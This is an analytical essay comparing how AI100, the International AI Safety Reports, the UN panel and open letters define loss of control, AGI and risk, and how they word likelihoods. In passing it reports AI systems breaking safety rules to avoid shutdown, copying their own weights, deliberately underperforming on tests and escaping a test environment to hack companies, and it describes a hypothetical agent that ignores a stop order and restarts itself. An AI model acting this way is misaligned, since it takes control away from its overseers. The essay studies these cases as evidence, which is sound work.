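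There is also reason for low confidence in the claim about scaling. Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on 18 November. According to the notice for the talk, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), it addressed why "the field's own insiders" in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go. If insiders misjudged the limits of scaling five years ago, their successors may be misjudging them now. The new panel does have better evidence, because people can measure the supply of text and the price of chips.

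Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, explained the earlier error in an hpd interview, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026). He said the 2021 report had been very positive about how quickly AI might develop but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when OpenAI's chatbot took AI to a mass public. Researchers used to believe that more intelligent machines would require new scientific insights, but it turned out that they only had to enlarge the systems they already had.

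The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The timetable supports the warning. Rahwan recalls that the writers made most of their progress at a workshop in Oxford early in 2026, and several rounds of comments followed before publication in November. But the warning applies equally to the whole report, even though a judgement about the limits of scaling may last only months and a description of how people used AI in 2024 will still be correct in 2030. The panel could have helped readers by saying which findings it trusted least.

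| Date | Source | Time wording | What it applies to | Last date it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | AI100, Stone and colleagues | "Imminent", "near future" | Threat to humankind, machines with long-term goals | Unclear, 2030 at the latest |
| October 2016 | NSTC | "At least decades" | General AI | October 2036 |
| January 2017 | JASON | "No present signs" | A revolution in AGI | January 2017 |
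| September 2021 | AI100, Littman and colleagues | None, grows with capability | Loss of meaningful control | None |
| November 2026 | AI100, as listed by Smith | "Now emerging" | Risks once seen as science fiction | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | AI100, as listed by Smith | "Next five years" | Surprise at the pace of AI | November 2031 |

### Did the evidence support only a near limit?

A defender of these panels could reply that they went as far as the evidence allowed. Experts can judge the next few years from existing systems and projects, but they have little evidence about later years, and long forecasts have a poor record. The NSTC committee recalled that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. On this view, "not in the near future" is careful wording, because a panel asked for a probability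 for 2050 would have to invent one.

The reply is right that the second sentence of the 2016 finding, which said that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and nobody was likely to soon, fairly described the laboratories of the time. But if the panel stopped early because it knew too little about the distant future, it should have said so in a line such as "We cannot judge the risk after 2025." Without that line, readers had to guess whether the panel had looked further ahead and seen no risk, or had not been able to look.

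The groups of 2016 and 2017 didn't keep to the near term either. Stone and colleagues doubted that superhuman robots were possible, and the NSTC committee forecast that general AI would not arrive for at least 20 years. If the evidence was too thin to support warnings about 2040, it was also too thin to support reassurance. Simon's mistake doesn't justify a late date. It shows that experts misjudge timing, and they have erred in the other direction since 2021, which is a reason to give wide ranges.

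Rahwan's account raises a harder problem because it also affects the near term. Experts can safely go from "no project leads there today" to "not in the near future" only if a dangerous capability needs a breakthrough that they would notice in advance. When a larger version of a familiar system can acquire new abilities, the absence of a visible breakthrough supports that forecast for a much shorter period than it once seemed to.

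The last takeaway of 2026 has a related weakness. Panels that have mostly been surprised by faster progress than they expected can do more than expect another surprise. They can move their estimates earlier until surprises in both directions seem equally likely, just as a weather forecaster whose predictions keep turning out five degrees too cold should add five degrees.

Experts can also estimate risks over a short period when asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a study of 272 specialists who used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see those of the group and then revise their own. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If current practice continued, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five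 years above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Those estimates may prove badly wrong, and a single severe hurricane could exceed the financial threshold, but the results are not reassuring even for such a short period.

AI100's repeated reports are a good answer to complaints about its short time limits. A panel does not need to look 30 years ahead if another will examine the question again in five. This works as long as little changes between reports, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after the second report, and the third appeared four years later.

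## What the statements count as AI, as danger and as loss of control

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. Five months later the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of growing evidence that AI agents violate their instructions, and cited laboratory systems that had broken safety rules to avoid a shutdown. Both findings can be true, because Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which people could hardly ever get control back, while the panel uses "loss of control" without defining it.

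These differences are harder to notice than a missing date or probability because the statements use the same terms. A panel decides which machines to assess and which outcomes to call dangerous before it weighs any evidence, and its mandate may have ruled out some subjects.

### From human-level machines to general-purpose AI

The early statements mostly dealt with machines that nobody had built. Panellists in 2009 discussed human-level AI, the NSTC committee wrote about general AI in 2016, and Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. An estimate that such a machine is decades away does not cover the dangers of less capable systems, such as a chatbot that helps fraudsters or a medical program that recommends the wrong drug.

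From 2023 the terms changed to cover products already on sale. The declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park referred to the "frontier" of AI, and the first international assessment, published in May 2024, was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*. "Advanced" and "frontier" compare a system with others of its time and don't specify a fixed level of ability. The interim report was more specific about loss of control, where its concern was general-purpose AI agents, "systems that can autonomously interact with the world, plan ahead, and pursue goals". That excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, however good its answers are.

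The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defined general-purpose AI more fully. A model is general-purpose if it can do "a wide variety of tasks", as it stands or after developers adapt it, and a system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. The model is the trained core, such as GPT-4, and the system is the product developers build around it, such as the ChatGPT app. A model that a company adapts to one narrow job still counts as general-purpose.

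The 2025 edition covers general-purpose AI but not narrow AI, even when both could do the same harm. Suppose two employers screen job applicants, one with an adapted large language model and the other with a program trained only to score CVs. Both might reject the same people for the same bad reasons, but only the first system falls within the edition's scope. Bengio acknowledged that narrow AI "can pose significant risks", including biased hiring, car crashes and harmful medical advice. The edition left it out because general-purpose AI had progressed fastest and researchers had studied its risks less.

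In 2026 Bengio and colleagues defined general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Their glossary contrasts it with AI specialised "for one specific function or domain". They list AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Read literally, the glossary excludes AlphaFold 3 because it works in a single domain. The 2025 edition of their report avoided this inconsistency by explicitly including AI that does many distinct tasks within one field. The wording could matter for findings on biological risk, where specialised models are relevant.

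Both editions concentrate on the most capable systems, and the systems that fit this definition change over time. The 2026 glossary describes frontier AI as AI that matches or exceeds "today's most advanced AI". In January 2025 the examples of leading systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a year later the list of language systems included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The writers don't have to revise this definition for every new product, but anyone who quotes an old finding about frontier AI may be applying it to systems the writers had never seen.

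The UN panel began with a broader definition, describing AI systems as machine systems that, "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". The word "learn" seems to leave out programs that only follow hand-written rules, although the panel said AI once meant symbolic programs of that sort. It then defined general-purpose AI almost exactly as Bengio had in 2025 and made it the main topic, while also covering task-specific AI.

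The panel credits task-specific AI with many of the measured benefits, such as disease screening and early warnings for farmers, while its warnings about deception and loss of control mostly concern general-purpose agents. Weighing the panel's benefits against its risks therefore partly means comparing different kinds of AI.

### Extinction, catastrophe and systemic risk

Some panellists in 2009 wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The term describes a process, which a person can expect without expecting harm. "Extinction" describes a result and has clear limits, but it excludes a disaster that kills a billion people, and nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction. Bengio quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction when discussing the possible consequences of loss of control.

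"Catastrophic" covers more and is much vaguer. The UN panel warned of "catastrophic outcomes" and gave the example of novices using AI maliciously in areas that include fraud, disinformation and biotechnology. The harm could range from a few thousand emptied bank accounts to a pandemic. Experts can set a minimum size, as they did in Saeri's study, where an event could qualify by causing more than a million deaths.

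"Systemic" has at least two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks from the high-impact capabilities of the models themselves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction.

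### How each edition defined loss of control

The 2024 interim report describes future scenarios in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents. The word "society" sets a high bar for loss of control. If a company loses control of its own agent but can still ask its cloud provider to cut the agent off, society can still constrain the agent.

The 2025 definition describes one or more general-purpose AI systems that nobody controls any longer, "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). It does not mention society. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the two forms that the 2025 edition distinguished. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because of competition or because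 they trust its judgement. In active loss of control, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it.

Neither form of loss of control had to end in disaster. Bengio compared it to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. The 2025 definition therefore depends on how hard it is to recover control and does not specify an amount of damage.

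Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control in two ways in 2026. They kept the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" in the executive summary and the glossary, but wrote in the chapter on the subject that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

A case can meet one of these definitions and not the other. If the only way to stop an agent is to switch off every data centre in a country, the path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case meets the chapter's definition but not the glossary's. If engineers have no idea on Monday how to stop an agent but find a simple fix on Tuesday, the case meets the glossary's definition on Monday. It never meets the chapter's, because regaining control is not extremely costly.

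The 2026 chapter also covers only the active form. Bengio and colleagues discuss scenarios similar to the passive form partly in a separate section on human autonomy. If a ministry had let AI make its decisions for so long that no official knew how to make them any more, a finding that current systems cannot cause loss of control, in the chapter's sense, would not apply to it. Bengio had noted in 2025 that researchers had studied passive scenarios very little, which is a reason for the narrower focus. But a reader could easily take the omission to mean that such scenarios are unlikely, when the lack of study is a reason for low confidence about them.

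*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the chapter's definition and reads it as limited to catastrophic or existential risks. The definition's wording is broader than that, because "extremely costly" describes regaining control, which could be difficult even if the agent did little damage. According to a footnote in the paper, cases where control cannot be regained will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

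The EU's code sets a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, with no minimum for duration, cost or damage. The *Playbook* found no common, clear definition that people could act on in either AI research or other safety-critical industries. It proposed three degrees of loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but not persistent, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and persistent.

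### An agent that ignores a stop instruction for an hour

A shipping company uses an agent built on a general-purpose model to reorganise its customer records. At two in the afternoon an engineer tells it to stop. It carries on, and when the engineer closes the program, the agent restarts through a scheduled task it had set up earlier. At three o'clock the staff withdraw its passwords, which stops it. They spend a day restoring files, and nobody is hurt.

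| Source | Deciding words | Does the hour count as loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | "Large-scale loss of control" | No, it involved one agent at one company |
| Interim report, 2024 | "Society can no longer meaningfully constrain" | No, the staff stopped it themselves |
| Bengio, 2025, and the 2026 glossary | "No clear path to regaining control" | No, unless the staff did not know how to stop it |
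| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 chapter | "Extremely costly or impossible" | No, stopping it was cheap |
| UN panel, 2026 | No definition | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | "Reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | Probably, as evidence of the risk |
| *Playbook*, 2025 | Severity and persistence | A "deviation", the lowest degree |

The 2026 glossary also defines "control" on its own, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. The engineer did not have that ability for an hour. By the glossary's definitions, the company lacked control of its agent but was not in a loss of control scenario. Bengio and colleagues treat unintended behaviour by present-day systems separately, in their section on reliability.

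If the agent had been running part of an electricity grid during that hour, and 40 people had died before the staff cut it off, the episode might be a bounded loss of control on the three-degree scale. It would still not meet the 2026 chapter's definition, because the staff regained control quickly and easily. If, instead, the agent had copied itself to thousands of servers around the world, where it did almost nothing but nobody could remove it, the episode would meet the chapter's definition even though it harmed no one. The three-degree scale, as summarised, has no name for an event that is persistent but not severe.

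A strict definition of loss of control helps governments plan, because they need different plans for an event they cannot reverse and for one that ends the same day. But under a strict definition, there may be no cases to study until it is too late to learn from them. Shorter episodes are the main evidence of how often agents resist a stop instruction and how quickly people recover. They also matter to regulators, because California's SB 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should report, and someone has to decide whether an episode lasting an hour counts.

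### What the UN panel may not assess

The General Assembly's resolution limits the UN panel to "the non-military domain", and the UN's *FAQ* on the panel repeats this limit. The panel therefore left out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. It also concluded that malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies fall outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

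Under its mandate, the panel may assess a terrorist group that uses an AI model to design a pathogen, but not an army laboratory that does the same. The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk from non-State actors remains poorly understood. Together, the mandate and the lack of evidence leave much of the danger from biological weapons unassessed.

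In the executive summary the panel says that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but it does not mention the restriction on military AI until the final chapter. A minister who reads only the summary could reasonably infer that the panel had considered military AI and found it less pressing than deepfakes, a judgement the panel did not make. The AI100 panel, which has no such restriction, found in the same year that military AI was already transforming active conflicts.

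The limit may have helped the resolution pass by consensus, since many governments would be reluctant to let a UN body examine their weapons programmes. But no other international assessment clearly fills the gap. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report left lethal autonomous weapons to other forums, and the 2026 edition has no section on military AI. The 2026 edition also drops several subjects covered in 2025, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It explains near the front that it has narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and aims to complement the UN panel's work on broader concerns. This is clearer than the UN panel's approach, because readers learn what is missing before they reach the findings.

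### Capabilities that people can test, and the AGI label

Bengio wrote in 2025 that AGI "lacks a universal definition" but typically means a possible future AI that is at least as good as humans at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The 2026 glossary keeps that description and calls such AI hypothetical, but omits the caveat that the term has no universal definition.

The definitions differ in substance, as earlier statements show. The NSTC committee required its general AI to match people at all cognitive tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. JASON required AGI to have long-term goals of its own. A program that outperformed people at all office work would meet the NSTC definition, but it would fail Grace and Salvatier's if it could not cut hair, and JASON's if it had no goals beyond its instructions.

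"Almost all" is also hard to apply because AI abilities are uneven. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. Whether such a system can do almost all cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are on the list. It would score much higher on a list made up mostly of mathematics than on one made up mostly of counting.

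A statement can instead describe what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, such as evading oversight and persuading people, and define each by observable outputs and effects. One is a system's ability to create or maintain copies of itself. This definition let them report that models did not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing, a key step towards copying themselves. They also reported that in one laboratory study a model had copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Later testers can repeat such tests to see whether the findings still hold, which they can't do with a statement that AGI has not arrived.

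Definitions based on tests also have problems. The UN panel warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Tests also become too easy, so a definition based on a fixed score can soon become outdated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the panel recorded a rise in the top score from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

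Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require not only certain capabilities but also a tendency to use them harmfully and a setting that gave the system the opportunity. Experts don't agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough. A list of capabilities can also omit the one that turns out to matter, whereas with a broad term such as AGI, readers can at least see that the worry is about machines that can do most things.

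Capabilities are still the better choice for stating findings, because people can correct a poor test, but no test can settle a dispute over a label. The term AGI is useful mainly for comparing forecasts over time, provided that each forecast keeps its definition. For example, the NSTC forecast that general AI would not arrive before 2036. If a system in 2035 matched people at every cognitive task except counting objects in pictures, that forecast would still be correct under the committee's own definition, which requires "all" tasks, but would probably be wrong under the 2026 glossary's definition, which requires "all or almost all".

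## Short statements and open letters that give no probability

Because people can only sign or refuse an open letter as a whole, every claim in it is a possible reason not to sign.

Suppose an organiser approaches 1,000 researchers, each of whom has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others. If they sign only when they accept every claim, a text with one claim gets about 800 signatures, a text with five gets 328 and a text with ten gets 107. Real losses are smaller, because people who accept one claim about AI risk tend to accept the next, and because many sign texts they only partly agree with. But an organiser who wants a long and varied list of signatories still has good reason to cut claims. Organisers cut likelihoods, dates and causes first, since experts disagree about them most. The remaining text usually states a priority or makes a request, which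 people can support for quite different reasons.

### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

The first of these letters dates from 11 January 2015 and had over 70 early signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The list on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later grew to 11,251 signatories. The Institute's founders and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, led the drafting, with help from other researchers.

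The letter called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but did not use the words "risk" or "danger". It was bolder about the benefits, saying that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". It claimed a "broad consensus" only that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its impact on society was likely to grow.

Hardly anyone in the field could object to that, and the signatories ranged from Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction. Bengio also signed, and around the same time he attributed the public worries to people reading too much science fiction, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by his former student David Krueger. Krueger complained in an email to Bengio's research group that the longer document attached to the letter lacked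 urgency, and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support".

The Institute had estimates it could have used in the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), published that October, reported that most AI researchers at the Institute's conference in Puerto Rico put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50 per cent. It added that nobody yet knew whether AI would be more like the internet, with relatively small risks, or more like nuclear technology. Both statements are more informative than anything in the letter, but fewer people would probably have signed if it had included either.

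Two years later the Future of Life Institute tried a different method. By its own account, its staff prepared for a January 2017 conference at Asilomar by compiling a list of views on how to manage AI, reducing it to draft principles and surveying the attendees about them. Small groups revised the list at the meeting, and the organisers kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. Several thousand people later signed the resulting 23 principles, and the California Legislature reprinted them in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023).

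One of these principles, "Capability Caution", opens with "There being no consensus" and advises people to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The drafters stated the disagreement among experts directly, rather than implying it with a "may", and based their advice on it. The advice applies in both directions, because being certain that AI has no upper limit is also a strong assumption. It would have ruled out the AI100 report's remark, four months earlier, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Its weakness is that nobody recorded how far apart the experts were. Some might have expected AI to stall below human level, or they might have disagreed only about how far above it AI could go.

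### The pause letter of March 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when the Institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

On likelihood, the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" says only that AI systems "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It presents the gravest danger as a question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Almost everyone would answer no, and a question cannot turn out to be false. Readers will still infer that the risk is real, although no signatory had to assert it.

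The pause letter made a far more exact request. Its signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Anyone could check the outcome in September, and the leading companies had not paused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed instead to hearings in the US Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, both of which may have had other causes.

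Some important people did not sign the letter because it was so exact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and few people at the leading laboratories signed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

Many who signed also had doubts. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong.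 One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. The respondents signed anyway, mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

The sample is small, and people with something to explain may have been more willing to reply, so it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many of the tens of thousands of signatories had such doubts. But even a few cases show that people can sign a letter without agreeing with every sentence in it. The Institute acknowledged this in its answers to critics, writing that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent".

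The number of people who signed the 2023 pause letter is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, while the Future of Life Institute lists 31,810. Signature checks may explain the gap, because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added the names of people who had never seen it.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

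Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, has told Canadian parliamentarians that he initiated the statement. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a short statement that would unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He thought a list of 30 interventions would dilute the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, quotes him warning that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

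More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of release, including Altman, who had criticised the pause letter, and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the best-known signatories of the pause letter, had not signed, and neither they nor the Center said why at the time.

The drafters did keep one contentious word, "extinction". "Serious harm" would have been easier to sign, but the statement's purpose was to break a silence about extinction. Krueger recalls that for most of his career the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their concerns only in private. In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of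 how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A public list of names can do this in a way that private conversations can't, because each expert can see that others are worried and that the others know it too.

### What "alongside" commits a signatory to

The word "alongside" puts AI on a list with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not rank the three, and it does not imply that they are equally likely or that governments should spend the same on each. A person could sign the statement while believing that nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI, or one-tenth as likely.

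Readers and the Center itself soon gave "alongside" a stronger meaning. Roose paraphrased it as "on a par with". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk in its headline as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that was not in the signed statement. The press release also limited the risk to "advanced, future AI systems", a sensible limit that was short enough to include in the statement itself.

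Readers also debated the choice of comparisons in the comments under the Center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. One asked why climate change was missing, since the world handles pandemics and nuclear weapons badly and treating AI the same way would not be very reassuring. Others replied that leaving it out was tactically right, because many people would refuse to rank AI alongside climate change. None of them spoke for the drafters, but they described the same pressure to drop anything that might put off signatories.

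The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that some risk exists but leaves its size and timing open. It also does not distinguish between machines that escape human control and people who use AI to design a virus.

### Signing at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent

A signatory who thinks extinction from AI this century is very improbable, with a 1 per cent chance, can sincerely agree with one who puts the chance at 50 per cent that preventing it belongs beside preventing pandemics. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

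For the second signatory, the expected death toll is four billion. That person may think the sentence greatly understates the risk, but sign it because it is the strongest text that Altman would also sign. Both signatories agree with the whole sentence, although one thinks the disaster is 50 times as likely as the other does.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent would probably disagree with someone who puts it at 50 per cent about what to do next. The first might want more safety research and better incident reporting as companies keep building, and the second would find it hard to justify building at all. But a person's estimate does not determine which policy they favour. James Koppel, one of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed about the pause letter, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humankind is reason enough not to develop powerful AI. A laboratory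 head with a much higher estimate might keep building it, believing that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

People sign when their estimate of a risk is above their personal threshold for calling it a global priority. That threshold could be one in ten for one person and one in ten thousand for another. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction comes to 800,000 expected deaths, which some people would consider enough to make it a priority. Nobody asked the signatories for their estimates or their thresholds, so readers can infer from a signature only that the person's estimate is probably above zero.

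### The critics and the drafters' replies

The easiest criticism to make was that the statement was vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Meyer thought the lack of detail helped attract people like Altman, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. Hendrycks replied that he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies that could reduce the risk. That is a fair defence of a first step, though in making it he conceded that the signatories had not agreed on any policy.

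Other critics objected to the statement's subject. The computational linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms that companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer also complained that the sentence distracted from propaganda and bias. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the statement might be more hype.

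The Center answered in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, and that governments could prepare for future ones as well. The Future of Life Institute had said much the same about the pause letter in March. Testing whether such statements crowd out work on present harms would take evidence from news coverage, budgets and laws, and in 2023 neither the critics nor the drafters offered measurements. The critics have a stronger case about the text, since the 22-word statement doesn't mention discrimination or fraud.

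Some suspected that the companies wanted strict rules because small competitors could not afford to follow them. Defenders of the statement answered that most signatories were academics, who would gain nothing from such rules. A commenter under the Center's announcement replied that professors could gain too, because a distant danger requires less of them than a present harm to which their own work contributes. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) advised readers to look for motives in the vocabulary, since one camp talks of safety and others of ethics, security or economics. Vocabulary helps readers identify who wrote a text but not decide whether the writers are right, because a person with a selfish reason to warn of a danger may still be correct.

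The most serious criticism is that people treat signatures as evidence of the danger itself. The Center encouraged this when it described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can show only that the signatories hold this view. Evidence of the danger would have to come from arguments and test results, and the statement contains neither.

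### Declarations and requests since 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between mainly Western and Chinese scientists. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first one in England in October 2023, and further meetings had taken place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai by July 2025. At most a few dozen people signed each declaration, after several days of in-person discussion.

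In Beijing in March 2024, a small group of signatories agreed on red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Because the group was small, it could agree on limits specific enough for testers to check a system against. The signatories called for these limits but gave no probability that a system would cross one.

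The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a stronger demand than any earlier letter made. Development would stay banned until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and the right among them.

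The totals for the two lists are not comparable, because the Institute opened its list to the public, whereas the Center had sought out experts and prominent people in 2023. The Institute's larger total therefore does not show that stronger claims keep their signatories. It is fairer to check who signed the first statement but not the second. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the Center's sentence on extinction, and none of them was on the Institute's list at its release.

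The ban also depends on a future expert consensus, but the statement doesn't specify which experts must agree or how safe superintelligence must be. If nine in ten experts thought superintelligence was 99 per cent safe, some signatories would consider the condition met, while others would find the remaining risk unacceptable. Lifting the ban would require a statement that gives a probability, which open letters leave out.

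Employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

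In a single sentence, which the AI education company SmarterX reprinted, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as being for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Employees who wanted to stop immediately could therefore sign alongside those who expected never to need the tools.

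OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's belief that "at some point in the future" progress may be so fast that the world will need to pace it. That sentence has two hedges and no date. The request is still reasonable because, like the 2009 panel's advice on malware, it depends little on the probability.

| Text | What signatories asked for | Nearest thing to a likelihood |
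|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | "Potential pitfalls" |
| Capability Caution, 2017 | No strong assumptions about the limits of AI | "No consensus" |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months | "Can pose profound risks" |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority | "The risk", of no stated size |
| Beijing declaration, March 2024 | Red lines for AI systems | No figure |
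| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI development | None |

### What a list of names can show

The 2009 report had attributed the gravest fears about AI to people outside the field. After May 2023 nobody could honestly do so, because the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The public learned from the list that named experts took the risk seriously, and a journalist could check this by calling them.

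A list of signatories does not show what share of a field agrees with a statement. If 20,000 people do research on AI, 350 signatures come from under 2 per cent of them, even if every signatory is a researcher. An organiser could collect that many whether 5 per cent of the field was worried or most of it. Surveys that ask a defined group for probabilities are better suited to measuring agreement, though many researchers don't answer them.

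Readers also cannot safely assume that a series of stronger letters reflects rising estimates of risk. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the mild 2015 letter backing a research agenda, the sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority, and *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 call for tools to slow their own industry down. They may have become more worried over those 11 years, or they may have been just as worried in 2015, when no one had offered them a stronger text to sign.

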